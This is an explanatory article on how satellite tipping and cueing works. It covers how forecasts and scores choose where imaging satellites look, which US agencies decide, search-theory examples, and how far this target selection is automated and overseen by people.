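# AI tipping and cueing: how forecasts direct satellites, and who checks the choice

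## What tipping and cueing is, and who decides where satellites look

Tipping and cueing is a way of dividing work between sensors. One source of information, often a sensor that covers a wide area in little detail, indicates that a place may deserve attention, and a second, sharper sensor then examines it in detail. Armed forces and intelligence agencies cannot photograph the whole Earth both closely and often, so they use satellites this way, and a person or a piece of software has to choose which places to examine.

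Large merchant ships, for example, carry transponders, radio devices that broadcast the ship's identity and position. Suppose one stops broadcasting in mid-voyage. That night a radar satellite sweeping the same stretch of sea detects a large hull where no transponder is broadcasting. The crew may be smuggling something, or the aerial may have broken, and the radar image is too coarse to show which. An operator passes the position to a satellite with a high-resolution camera, which photographs the ship the next morning, and an analyst can see whether a second vessel lies alongside. Companies already sell the radar imagery for this kind of search. Defense One's *Space Force's intelligence ‘marketplace’ gets funds to expand* (2025) opens with imagery of vessels with their transponders off, from ICEYE, a Finnish radar company with a US arm.

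The silent transponder and the unexplained echo are both tips, meaning information that suggests a place or object deserves a closer look. The cue is the instruction that directs the camera satellite. Tasking means assigning a sensor to observe a given place at a given time, whether or not a tip prompted it. Collection is the gathering of images, signals or other data, but not their analysis. A look is one observation of one place by one sensor.

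Tips and cues also differ in whether the recipient is expected to act. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) defines a tip as a broadcast that reports a detection to every relevant sensor operator, without expecting any of them to act on it. A cue is usually an instruction with a time limit, and it follows from an arrangement that planners made beforehand. Unlike a tip, it means that a person or an automated system has decided to use a sensor.

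### Why looks are scarce

A camera satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half and cannot stop over a target. Its orbit determines when it comes within range of a given port or airfield, and during the few minutes of each pass it can point at only one place at a time. The National System for Geospatial Intelligence, the group of US agencies and military services that make and use such imagery, lists the drawbacks of government satellites in its *Geospatial Intelligence (GEOINT) Basic Doctrine* (2018) as few opportunities to collect, little continuous coverage and competition for priority. Aircraft can stay over a target for hours, but hostile airspace keeps them out, while satellites can pass above it.

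A more detailed image also covers less ground. A camera records a limited number of pixels, so halving the width of ground that each pixel covers reduces the total area to a quarter. Planet, a US satellite company, operates satellites for both wide coverage and fine detail. Its small Dove satellites, more than 180 of them by the count in Planet's *New Space Opportunities Supplying the Future of Tip and Cue Strategies*, take a daily picture of the whole Earth. When that picture changes in an interesting way, an analyst can cue one of the company's SkySat satellites for a closer look. These close-up images are scarcer than the daily picture. Dockstader (2021), in *Future Trends in New Space*, a white paper for Planet, argues that the Earth is too large and changes too often for any single satellite system to serve every need. Planet has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells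 both kinds of imagery, but the trade-off between detail and area follows from geometry.

Cloud, haze and darkness further reduce the supply of useful looks. Cueing an ordinary camera to a place under solid cloud wastes a look. Radar satellites supply their own illumination and can collect images day or night in almost any weather, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA, 2025), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. That is one reason the ship in the example turned up first on radar.

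Launching more satellites only partly relieves the shortage. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the US government's spy satellites, has put more than 200 into orbit over the past few years. But NRO (2026) quotes its principal deputy director, Bill Adkins, telling an industry conference that the agency's capability is "not infinite" and that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this". Adkins was asking companies for more satellites and better software, so he had reason to stress the shortage. Still, his claim is consistent with NGA's forecast that the volume of available imagery and related data will triple over the next decade. The shortage of looks causes a permanent loss when no satellite takes an image, whereas an analyst can return next month to an image that nobody has examined.

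### From a request to an image

Military staffs divide the work of answering a question into five activities: tasking, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination (TCPED). As the UK Ministry of Defence describes them, tasking covers receiving a request and allocating sensors to it. Collection produces raw data, and processing makes the data usable. Exploitation establishes what the data show and what they mean, and dissemination gets the result to the people who need it. The five need not run in order. Exploitation can reveal a need for more data, and most tips arise this way, when a person or program examines what one sensor collected and finds a reason to task another.

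Staff choose targets during the tasking step, and the ministry describes how they do it. Its outline probably applies to American practice too, because its planning charts derive partly from US and NATO publications, although the ministry calls parts of the document exploratory. Users first submit requirements, each specifying a place, a time and the kind of signal or image they want. Requirements staff send back vague or impossible ones, merge duplicates, check whether past or planned collection already answers the question, and rank the rest by the commander's priorities. A collection manager then works down the list, matching sensors to requirements until no sensors are left.

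A sensor on its way to an important target may also collect on several minor ones it passes, and an owner may offer spare capacity without promising to deliver. Even so, the ministry expects many requirements to go unmet. The staff tell the requester when a requirement has missed the priority threshold, and they carry it into the next planning round if it still stands. They can also pass an unmet requirement up to a higher headquarters. A requester who is refused therefore knows that nobody looked, but there is no trace of the places nobody asked about.

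Tips fit awkwardly into this routine because they often arrive after the staff have settled the plan. Before the mission begins, the staff can insert an urgent request, but the later it comes, the higher its priority must be to justify the disruption. Once the mission is under way, a manager weighs the new target against the old ones, often over secure chat, and redirects a sensor within the limits of their delegated authority. The ministry wants staff to record such decisions and add detail afterwards where they can, but the fastest decisions may well be the least documented.

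### Who chooses in the United States

Several American organisations share this work and have argued about it. The NRO builds and operates the government's satellites. NGA has historically handled satellite tasking and decided whose requests come first, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained*, a trade-press account from September 2026. NGA calls this job "informed collection orchestration", meaning that its staff direct both government and commercial sensors according to ranked requirements.

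Since 2024 NGA has been building a shared office for this purpose, the Joint Mission Management Center. Albon (2024) reported the announcement in *National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency creating space intel hub*, when the center was still a concept. A year later NGA said that it had established the center with the US Space Force, and that the center brings military users into the collection process and ranks requirements daily. The agency still described real-time coordination of all the satellites as something to come.

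NGA's authority is weaker over sensors that belong to commanders in the field. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3115.15* (2011) provides for "advisory tasking" of these sensors, which is in effect a request sent to the commander through a defence collection manager. A regional commander can redirect an aircraft almost at once but has to queue for a satellite.

Commanders who do not want to queue can buy commercial imagery and analysis. GAO's *National Security Space* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes who was responsible for these purchases as of August 2026. The NRO is the main buyer of commercial imagery for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, a role it took over from NGA in 2017. NGA is the main buyer of commercial analysis. A Space Force unit, the Joint Commercial Operations Cell, buys unclassified data and analysis to answer requests from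 the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The NRO's principal contract, worth $4 billion, covers optical images from Vantor, Planet Labs and BlackSky. By comparison, the Space Force cell spent $76.8 million between January 2023 and September 2025, including spending on data for tracking objects in space.

The part of the cell's work that concerns the ground is called Tactical Surveillance, Reconnaissance and Tracking, or TacSRT. Military units post requests, and companies compete to fill them. Defense Daily's *Use Of Commercial Imagery Under TacSRT Likely To Grow* reports that a Space Force official described it as an option for commanders whose needs the national satellites do not meet, and added that those satellites do meet many needs. In December 2024, one such purchase helped US Southern Command identify possible clandestine airstrips in Ecuador. The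 Ecuadorian government received the product, then investigated the airstrips and disabled them.

Here, a commander buys a finished report. GAO describes three price bands that the government approved in advance in December 2025. In the cheapest, the company uses only existing or free images, so no satellite takes a new one. In the middle band, the company acquires one to 20 new images, and in the most expensive, more than 20. The commander's request sets the question, but the supplier seems to make part of the decision about where and when to look.

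The official roles are only partly settled. The Space Force and the NRO agreed that the NRO would operate new satellites for tracking moving vehicles, while the Space Force would manage their tasking on commanders' behalf. A former intelligence official told reporters that NGA felt "completely cut out of the loop". ExecutiveGov describes the dispute as resolved by two agreements the Space Force made in 2025, one with the NRO and one with NGA; Defense Daily's *NGA, Space Force Agree On Roles And Responsibilities For TacSRT* covers the signing of the second. As these outlets describe them, both agreements concern commercial imagery and data, and neither clearly settles who ranks the targets of the moving-vehicle satellites. Even for commercial imagery, GAO found that by March 2026 the Department of Defense had still not acted on a 2022 recommendation to write clear roles for buying it into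 its guidance.

### Rules, detections and forecasts

A tip can be based on a fixed rule, a detection in existing data, or a forecast. Each needs a different kind of checking.

Planners write a rule down in advance. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this a "contract" and gives an example: a radar platform that tracks moving objects warns a protected unit of anything approaching within 5 kilometres, and a platform with a video camera then investigates. For the ship, the rule might be to look at any vessel whose transponder has been silent for six hours. Anyone can find the blind spots in such rules by reading them, without examining any data. The radar rule, for example, would miss a vehicle that waits 6 kilometres away.

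A detection starts from something a sensor has recorded. For example, NGA officials told GAO that the agency had successfully tested a company's algorithm, which finds places where tree cover has disappeared, for spotting new illicit airstrips. The clearing is already in an image, and a closer look establishes whether it is a runway or a farmer's field. Such algorithms produce both false alarms and misses, but a second analyst can open the same image and disagree. NGA reports using AI to sift its data and send such tip-offs "to systems, collectors, and analysts".

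A forecast is a model's estimate of the probability that something will be at a given place and time. For example, a model might use the ship's speed and the past routes of similar ships to estimate a 60% probability that it will meet another vessel off a certain cape on Thursday. A satellite can then be in position with its camera ready before anything happens there. The British definition of a tip does not cover this case, since nobody has detected the meeting. A reviewer can examine the model and the past data, but there is no image from Thursday to check until a satellite takes one.

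Forecasting is an old part of intelligence analysis. The ministry counts prediction among an analyst's ordinary duties, and gives the example of judging that an enemy formation will probably return to barracks after finishing an exercise. A model can make such estimates for thousands of places at once and pass them as scores to the software that schedules satellites. NGA set its analysts the aim of developing models "to anticipate our adversaries’ actions" in *GEOINT CONOPS 2022*, a planning document that was public by 2016, but this stated aim is weak evidence that such a system now directs satellites.

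Detection and forecasting also overlap more than the definitions suggest. In the ship example, the camera satellite had to point at where the ship would be the next morning, so even that cue included a small forecast, over a few hours and a few dozen miles. The longer the time between observations, the more the choice of where to point depends on the model.

Any of these tips can lead to a cue with or without a person's consent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. The radar echo appears on a screen, and the camera satellite stays on its old plan until a collection manager agrees to change it. With a human on the loop, the software issues the cue itself, and a person watches and can stop it if they notice before the satellite passes. Planet describes the first arrangement as present practice, with analysts who receive the tip and then cue the second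 satellite, and looks forward to automation guiding the second satellite directly. Both terms apply to a particular step, so a collection manager may approve every cue while software alone decides which tips the manager sees.

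## How a forecast becomes a satellite task

Software gathers tips, forecasts where each object will be, scores the candidates and fits the best ones into the satellites' schedule. After a satellite takes an image, more software looks for objects in it, and the result is used in the next forecast.

Governments publish little about how their systems turn forecasts into satellite tasks. *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (Weissman, Ivry and Cohen, 2025) describes one possible design in detail. The three engineers, from the Technion in Israel, present a fully automatic system and test parts of it on ships off the US East Coast. The system is a research prototype, and they do not claim that any agency uses it.

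### Gathering tips and forecasting positions

In this design, a tip can come from outside data or from an earlier satellite image. For ships, the outside data are Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder broadcasts. A neural network called TrAISformer learns shipping routes from past broadcasts and predicts a ship's next positions from its recent track. The software compares each new broadcast with the prediction made from data up to an hour earlier, and raises a tip if the ship is more than 3 kilometres from its predicted position. The ship may be off its predicted position because the crew are heading to an illicit meeting, or because they slowed down for a repair.

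This method finds only ships that broadcast AIS signals. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) notes that much of the world's fleet, mainly vessels shorter than 15 to 20 metres, is not required to carry a transponder, and that crews can broadcast a false identity or position. A gap in a ship's signal is also hard to interpret. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposed design for finding ships that hide, lists poor coverage, device failure, weather and legal exemption as possible causes, alongside deliberate disabling. The design therefore compares each gap with radar, ordinary images and maps.

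After the tip, the software has to work out where the ship will be when a satellite passes. Delay makes this much harder, as Morse (1974) explains in *Search Theory*, because a ship that was seen once and then lost could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its top speed multiplied by the time since the sighting. For a ship with a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, the radius grows from 20 kilometres after one hour to 120 kilometres after six, and the area grows 36-fold.

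A good forecast shrinks that circle a great deal. Weissman and colleagues tested TrAISformer on three weeks of broadcasts that they had kept out of its training. Its average error was about 1.5 kilometres one hour ahead, 4.8 kilometres at three hours and 7.2 kilometres at six. (They label these figures "mean squared error" but give them in kilometres. If the figures are really squares, the typical errors are about 1.2 kilometres at one hour and 2.7 at six.)

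On either reading, the error is much larger than the area to be imaged for each ship cue, a square only 200 metres across. A camera with a wider frame might still catch the ship, but the paper does not report how often it would. The averages also cover all the ships in the test, while the cues are for ships that the model has just misplaced by more than 3 kilometres, so its next forecast for those ships is probably worse than average.

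### Choosing between four ports

With more candidates than looks, the software needs a score for each. A common basis is expected value, which multiplies three numbers:

expected value = probability that the target is there × importance of the target × chance of detecting it if it is there

For example, if there is a 50% chance that a target is present, an 80% chance that the satellite would detect it, and the target has an importance of 4, the expected value of the look is 0.5 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.6.

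Most of this arithmetic comes from search theory, which US Navy researchers developed during the Second World War to find submarines. Koopman (1957) completed a three-part public account of it, *The Theory of Search*. The second part, *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (1956), covers the uncertainty of detection, which is why the formula includes the third number. Morse, who headed the Navy's research group, later set out the case of several sites that may each hold a target. His rule is to spread the search effort so as to maximise the sum, across sites, of the probability that a target is there times the chance of detecting it. That sum is the expected number of targets found, and weighting each site by its importance turns it into a measure of value.

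The choice of what to maximise can change where a satellite looks. Suppose a satellite can view two of four ports on its next pass, and a camera always detects a ship that is there. The ports are far apart and what happens in one reveals nothing about the others. A model gives these probabilities that each port holds a ship of interest, and a commander has assigned the importance:

| Port | Probability | Importance | Expected value | Uncertainty (bits) |
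|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

A commander who wants to find as many ships as possible should point the satellite at A and B, where it will find 1.4 ships on average. But looking at A will probably confirm what everyone already expected.

The last column measures uncertainty in bits, using the formula −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability. It ranges from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a fair coin toss. B and C are the better choice for an analyst who wants to reduce uncertainty, because looking at them removes 1.88 bits, compared with 1.47 for A and B. However, they yield fewer finds than A and B, with an average of 0.8.

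Looking at D and A gives the highest expected value, a total of 1.9. The look at D has only a 1 in 20 chance of finding a ship, but a ship there matters 20 times as much as a ship anywhere else. An auditor who judged this schedule by its hit rate, the share of looks that find what was sought, would mark it down for including D, even though that choice follows directly from the commander's priorities.

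Expected value also has a weakness, because it assigns no value to a look that finds nothing. A commander might care a great deal about confirming that D is empty, for example before sending a convoy past it. To make the software account for this, a planner has to add it as a separate goal.

Search theorists argued for decades about whether finding a target and gaining information about its location require different search plans. Pierce (1978) reviewed the dispute in *A New Look at the Relation Between Information Theory and Search Theory*, written for the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. In one example, taken from a 1971 paper by Pollock, a target is in one of three cells, with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the target is in the cell searched, the sensor is certain to detect it in the first cell, but has a 40% chance in the second and a 30% chance in the third.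 A single look is most likely to find the target in the third cell, with an 18% chance, compared with 10% in the first. But looking in the first cell yields more than three times as much information, because it settles whether the target is there.

Pierce found that this conflict often disappears as the searcher gets more looks. Over a broad middle range of effort, the plan most likely to find the target also yields the most information. With very little effort, the two goals can still require different plans. His model has one target that stays in one cell, so it does not apply directly to four independent ports. Still, a satellite that can give each port at most one look seems closer to the low-effort case, where the designers' choice of goal can change the plan.

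### Where the weights come from

The 20 in the port example is a judgement about consequences, namely that a ship at D matters 20 times as much as a ship at A. Analysts can't check this against imagery, because it depends on what the commander fears and intends to do. They can check the model's 5% by counting, since about 20 of every 400 ports given that forecast should have a ship.

The schedule is sensitive to this judgement. If the commander lowers D's importance from 20 to 9, its expected value falls to 0.45, below B's 0.5, and the satellite looks at A and B instead. With the importance still at 20, D loses its place if the model's probability falls below 2.5%. Telling a 5% chance from a 2% one takes a long record of looks. If ships at D usually shelter under a roof and the camera would detect only four in ten, D's expected value falls to 0.4 and it also loses its place.

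Weissman and colleagues' score for a ship contains judgements of the same kind, although the formula looks technical. It is a weighted average of two parts:

score = α × (1 − threshold ÷ forecast error) + (1 − α) × urgency

The first part rises as the ship strays further from its forecast. The second, urgency, is higher when the model can forecast that type of ship with 95% confidence for only a few hours ahead. The number α sets the balance between the two, and the engineers chose 0.5. They also set the forecast time to three hours for every ship, so urgency was the same for all ships in their experiment.

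With these settings, and assuming the urgency formula uses a natural logarithm, a ship 6 kilometres from its forecast position scores about 0.46, and one just over the 3-kilometre threshold scores about 0.21. The engineers also added 100 imaginary fixed places with random scores between 0.05 and 0.25, so before any allowance for time, nearly every tipped ship ranked above nearly every fixed place. The score does not account for the ship's cargo, its owner, why anyone would want to see it, or the chance of detection. It is a priority number between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.46 does not mean a 46% probability.

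Other schedulers take such numbers as given. In *Efficient Policy Learning with Hybrid Evaluation-Based Genetic Programming* (2026), each request comes with an "expected profit", and the software looks for the schedule with the highest expected total. Even an excellent scheduling method can be given badly chosen profits.

Designers can also define a good schedule differently. In *Scheduling Agile Earth Observation Satellites with Onboard Processing and Real-Time Monitoring*, Mercado-Martínez, Soret and Jurado-Navas (2025) defined a set of priority indicators for scheduling repeated monitoring of many targets. Their scheduler reduced the variance in how often the satellites monitored each target by up to 83% compared with serving requests in order of arrival. A commander who cares far more about one port than about the other targets might not want observations spread so evenly.

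A US military prototype lets operators change the weights. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes MACHINA, which the Space Force built to direct ground telescopes that watch objects in orbit. Operators, or other machines, enter objectives with a priority level. The software breaks these into requests for individual telescopes and looks for the schedule that scores best on a "configurable reward function". Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that no single metric defines the best schedule for this work. Whoever configures the function therefore partly determines every later choice of schedule.

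### Fitting the cues into a satellite pass

Once a tip has a score, Weissman and colleagues' software turns the tip into a cue, which consists of a place, requirements for the sensor, and a curve showing how the value of an image changes over time. For a fixed place, the curve rises to a peak and then falls. For a ship, it falls from the moment of the tip because the forecast gets worse. The engineers chose a rate that cuts the value by 18% every hour, which halves it in about three and a half hours.

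That rate seems low given their own forecast errors. The average error grows from 1.5 to 2.8 kilometres between the first and second hour, so the area in which the ship might be more than triples. Once that area is larger than the camera's frame, the chance of catching the ship should fall faster than 18% an hour. A designer could use the errors to calculate how the chance declines over time, but here people chose this rate too.

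The scheduler then looks for the set of cues and imaging times with the highest total value. Each image must be taken while a suitable satellite can see the target. The satellite also needs enough time to take each image and turn, or slew, towards the next target. Many schedulers also plan when to send the data to a ground station, as *Reconfigurable Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Problem* (2025) explains, but Weissman and colleagues leave this out.

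Their method first ranks the cues, mostly by value, by how little their time windows overlap with those of other cues, or by a mixture of the two. It gives each cue its best available time, then shifts the times in small steps to reduce clashes while keeping the total value high. If clashes remain, it tries a shorter list from the top of the ranking. Once a list fits, it goes back through the rejected cues and adds any that there is still room for. The resulting schedule is good but not guaranteed to be the best, because the small steps can stop at a point where only a large rearrangement would improve it.

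The experiment covered the evening of 30 March 2024, in UTC, over a patch of sea and coast near New York. TrAISformer's errors produced four ship tips that day, which brought the total to 104 cues with the 100 imaginary places. The engineers simulated three real satellites, two of Planet's SkySats and one from China's commercial Jilin-1 series, each with a single pass of 80 to 87 seconds. For 19 cues, no satellite passed at a time when the image would have had any value. Of the remaining 85, the scheduler placed 81 to 83, depending on the settings.

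The setting that ranked cues purely by value scheduled 81 of them, for a total value of 8.983. Another setting scheduled 83 but reached only 8.970. The difference is tiny, but it shows why the number of completed tasks is a poor measure of a scheduler.

The experiment supports the claim that the method can fit many requests into short passes. It is much weaker evidence of how well the method chooses when there isn't room for every request, since at most four feasible cues were left unscheduled, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence expects many real requirements to go unmet. The engineers did not compare their scheduler with another one or with a human planner. They also allowed up to 100% cloud cover, so an overcast sky would not have ruled out an ordinary camera. They acknowledge that the software treats conditions such as light and cloud as fixed while it works, and that it cannot insert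 an urgent cue partway through. They leave the design of better value functions to future research.

### From the image back to the forecast

In the full design, the software sends its orders to the satellite operators and records whether each image succeeded. One program then detects objects in the image, and a vision-language model describes the scene. The software compares the results with earlier images of the place and combines the differences into a relevance score, again using weights that somebody has to choose. If the score passes a threshold, the image becomes a new tip.

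Weissman and colleagues illustrated this with the *HMM Garnet*, a container ship for which their software had raised a tip. Instead of tasking a satellite to test the method, they found an image from Sentinel-2, a European survey satellite that had passed at a suitable time, and a vision-language model captioned it. The example shows that the parts can be connected, but not that the forecast found a ship other methods would have missed.

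Their feedback also lacks a step that search theorists consider basic. If a satellite looks at a port and the image shows no ship, how much less likely is it that a ship was there? The answer depends on the chance of detection. If p is the probability before the look and d is the chance of detecting a ship that is there, then after an empty look the probability is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Port A has a 0.9 probability of holding a ship. If the camera detects only 80% of the ships that are there, then in 100 such cases, 90 ports hold a ship and the camera misses 18 of them. The other 10 ports are empty. That makes 28 empty images, 18 of them from ports that hold a ship. An empty image therefore lowers the probability only from 0.9 to 18 ÷ 28, or about 0.64, so port A is still more likely than not to hold a ship.

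A second empty look lowers the probability to 0.26 and a third to 0.07, but only if each look has an independent 80% chance of detecting a ship that is there. If the same obstacle blocks every look, the later ones add almost no information. For example, if the ship is under a roof, the calculated probability falls towards zero even though the ship is still there.

Something similar happened in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) report in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* that ships listened for 31 days for the locator beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. Two later sonar searches also failed. French investigators then asked Stone's team to map the wreck's most likely locations, taking account of all the failed searches.

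The team represented the possible locations by 75,000 points and applied a many-place version of the empty-look formula after each failed search. This required a chance of detection for the listening ships. The team put a sensor's chance of hearing a working beacon at 0.9, and refused to go higher because manufacturers' and operators' figures tend to be optimistic. They gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The chance of hearing at least one beacon was then 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The team settled on 0.77, which cut the weight of every point the ships had covered to 23% of its previous value, before rescaling.

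The wreck was in the area the ships had covered. Investigators later recovered one of the beacons, connected it to a charged battery and got no signal, so the crash had probably disabled both. The team had suspected this and drawn a second map that assumed the beacons had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after a week of searching. Stone and colleagues write that they should have treated beacon failure as one of the unknowns in a single map. The satellite equivalent would be to keep a separate probability that the target is somewhere the camera cannot see it.

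Finding nothing in one place can also change the estimates for other places. The wreck was in only one place, so ruling out one area made every other area more likely. In the port example, each port may or may not hold its own ship, so finding nothing at A leaves B at 0.5. If analysts are following a single ship that must be in one of the four ports, finding nothing at A should raise the estimates for the other three. If the programmer uses the wrong assumption, the satellite will look in the wrong place next.

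Ships are harder to search for than wrecks because they move. When the US Navy looked for its lost submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, the search team found the wreck within 200 yards of the most probable cell on the analysts' map, according to INFORMS (2017), the professional society for operations research. Stone recalls there that search theory at the time applied mostly to stationary targets. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident* (2026) describes a drone that looks for people in the water by always heading for the most probable spot. It notes that the usual way of updating the probabilities does not allow for people drifting back into areas the drone has already seen. After a satellite finds no ships at a port, the estimated chance of finding one there should rise again as new ships have time to arrive.

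All these calculations use the planner's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a plan's real chance of success from the chance its planner calculates. The paper shows that, for a stationary target, the real chance approaches certainty if an optimal search continues indefinitely. This guarantee does not extend to a satellite that gets only a few looks at a moving ship.

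How the estimates are updated after each pass can determine whether the satellite ever looks at a neglected port. In the earlier example, the commander maximises expected value, and the chance of detection is 80% at every port. The satellite looks at D and A and finds nothing. If no ships move, the estimate for A falls to 0.64 and the estimate for D to about 0.01, so the satellite looks at A and B on the next pass. If it finds nothing there either, C ranks first on the third pass. But if ships come and go so quickly that every estimate returns to its starting value between passes, the software picks D and A every time. The satellite then never looks at B or C unless someone reserves a few looks for randomly chosen places, and without those looks a model trained only on these images gets no new information about either port.

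## How much of the choice is already automated

Satellite companies already use software to schedule their satellites, and the NRO has automated part of its own scheduling. It is less clear how often software also chooses which places to image. Engineers have had software do this in a few small trials, one company has claimed that its software does so routinely, and the NRO has described it as a research aim. The agency does not appear to have published how often its satellites image a place that no person selected.

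### Suggesting, scheduling and selecting

Some software only suggests targets. In 2023, an executive at HawkEye 360, which locates radio transmitters from orbit, told the magazine Aerospace America that machine learning can work through millions of detected positions and recommend a few, such as vessels that may be doing something illicit. The customer then decides whether to send a camera satellite for a closer look. The software doesn't control the camera, but it still has a lot of influence over the choice because nobody will read through the other positions.

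Other software schedules targets that people have chosen. Customers of Capella Space, a US company with radar satellites, select a location, and an automatic scheduler finds the satellite best placed to image it, according to SpaceNews. Planet's executive told Aerospace America that the company receives tens of thousands of orders at a time for its SkySats and plans them with a lot of automation. But if the satellites cannot image every target, the scheduler determines which ones are left out.

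Software can also select the targets itself when a person gives it only a goal. A commander who asks for a photograph of pier 4 at noon has picked the target. If the commander instead asks for a warning when a certain ferry leaves its usual route, the software has to work out where and when to point a satellite.

### Sentient, the NRO's research programme

The most ambitious official description of automated selection concerns Sentient, an NRO research programme. The agency released several short papers about it in February 2019, with many passages blacked out. *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019) describes a plan to replace the usual sequence of tasking, collection and analysis with a system organised around intelligence problems. Its objectives include demonstrating automatic tasking and collection, cataloguing normal patterns and detecting anomalous behaviour.

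Suppose patrol boats leave a naval base every Monday and return every Friday. Software like Sentient would learn the pattern from past images and radio signals. If the boats were still out on Saturday, it would flag an anomaly, work out which observation would best show where they had gone, and order it. Each step corresponds to something the NRO wanted Sentient to do. In talking points dated September 2016, the NRO (2019) also said the programme would use observed activity and historical intelligence to "model and anticipate" what adversaries might do next.

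The NRO's overview *Sentient Program* (2019) describes Sentient as "an automated tipping and cueing system" for which analysts were to set the goals. People start with an intelligence problem and break it down into signs that a sensor could detect, the sensors that might detect them, and ways of targeting those sensors. The NRO calls the result a "mission thread". Software then combines data from several kinds of sensor, predicts new activity and directs collection. Analysts receive alerts, and a visual interface is supposed to help them understand the automated decisions.

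According to the talking points, analysts will be involved "throughout the cycle" while tasking happens "at machine speed". Both could be true if analysts write the mission threads in advance and then watch the alerts. They would then be on the loop at most, and it is unclear from the released text whether an analyst could cancel a task before the satellite passed.

These papers are good evidence of the NRO's aims, but they do not reliably show what it has. The white paper describes Sentient as a research environment for demonstrating technologies "ultimately necessary" to the full vision. In a shorter summary, the NRO (2019) wrote that the programme "will continue to investigate" ways of alerting analysts and tasking satellites. The released passages contain no count of automatic tasks, no hit rate and no comparison with human planners.

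Some version was probably running, though, because the overview offers analysts training in how to create a Sentient account, monitor alerts and retrieve the images collected. This does not show how well the prototype worked or what the NRO uses now.

### The NRO's larger fleet

The NRO now has more than 200 additional satellites to manage. Scolese (2026), speaking as the agency's director in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, said the fleet would outgrow what human operators could manage. Adkins (2026), in *Vigilance Without Delay*, said the new constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025. That is an average of one every 79 seconds, so having a person approve each one separately would take a round-the-clock staff.

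The figure of about 400,000 collections is hard to reconcile with another official's count. On 3 December 2025 the agency's deputy director, Major General Chris Povak, put the total since the first launch in 2024 at just over 160,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. The constellation is very unlikely to have made the other 240,000 in the last four weeks of the year, so the two officials may have counted different things.

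The clearest public statement about present practice concerns scheduling. Povak listed satellite scheduling among the jobs the agency has begun to automate, and also said that the days of manual processes with people in or on the loop "are gone". Adkins went further, saying that AI allows the satellites "adaptive tasking, autonomous operation", but did not explain the phrase. It could mean that a satellite skips a cloudy target, or that it finds a new one itself.

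People still set at least some of the goals. The NRO (2025) presents direct tasking by the combatant commands as a benefit of the new satellites, along with more control for military users over the timing and frequency of collection.

The agency also wants users to be able to ask for information in plain language. At a conference in September 2025, Scolese gave the example of a user who asks for a count of ships in the Taiwan Strait and leaves the system to get the answer. Operators have traditionally told each satellite what to do, according to Breaking Defense's *NRO needs AI to manage more than 200 (and counting) satellites*. In the new arrangement, software would work out which sensors to point where and when, and combine the results into one report.

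This would transfer more of the choice to software than it may seem, because a question about the strait does not include a list of places to look. Suppose the software divides the strait into 100 patches of sea and the available satellites can view 40 of them that day. The software then has to pick the 40 and estimate the number of ships in the other 60. The user, who has never seen the list of patches, receives a single number and cannot tell how much of it is an estimate unless the report includes that.

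By May 2026 this was still partly a plan. Scolese said "we need to get to a point" where software instantly turns plain-language requests into instructions for the satellites. The NRO was fielding an agentic framework, software in which language models carry out a series of steps, to coordinate actions across its systems. Scolese said future "collection agents" would monitor gaps in what the agency knows and help drive collection against new military priorities. This is close to Sentient's old aims, but he did not mention Sentient or say who would approve an agent's choice.

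The NRO is also testing satellites that make decisions on board. Scolese told the 2025 conference that a couple of satellites called Big Impact were testing autonomous operations "where they can make decisions". According to Breaking Defense, the deputy director said in an earlier speech that Big Impact 2, launched in early 2025, consisted of two small satellites for testing miniature optics and AI. Neither official said what the satellites decide or how well they do it.

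### Dynamic Targeting

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has been much more open about a test of its own. In Dynamic Targeting, a satellite looks ahead along its path, finds a gap in the clouds and points its camera there. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) says the first flight test was in mid-July 2025 and the whole process took less than 90 seconds, without any human involvement. The British company Open Cosmos built and operates the briefcase-size satellite, CogniSAT-6, and the Irish company Ubotica supplied the equipment that runs the AI.

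Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground ahead. It has to tilt because it has no separate forward-looking camera.
2. As it tilts back, a neural network on board marks the clouds in the photograph.
3. The software measures how cloudy the scene is at each position from left to right across the satellite's path.
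4. It slides a window, as wide as the final photograph, across these measurements and picks the position with the least cloud.
5. It looks up how far the satellite must roll sideways to photograph that strip, using a table that engineers calculated on the ground.
6. The satellite rolls and takes the final photograph as it passes over.

The table has to allow for the Earth's rotation, which can carry the ground almost 42 kilometres sideways in 90 seconds.

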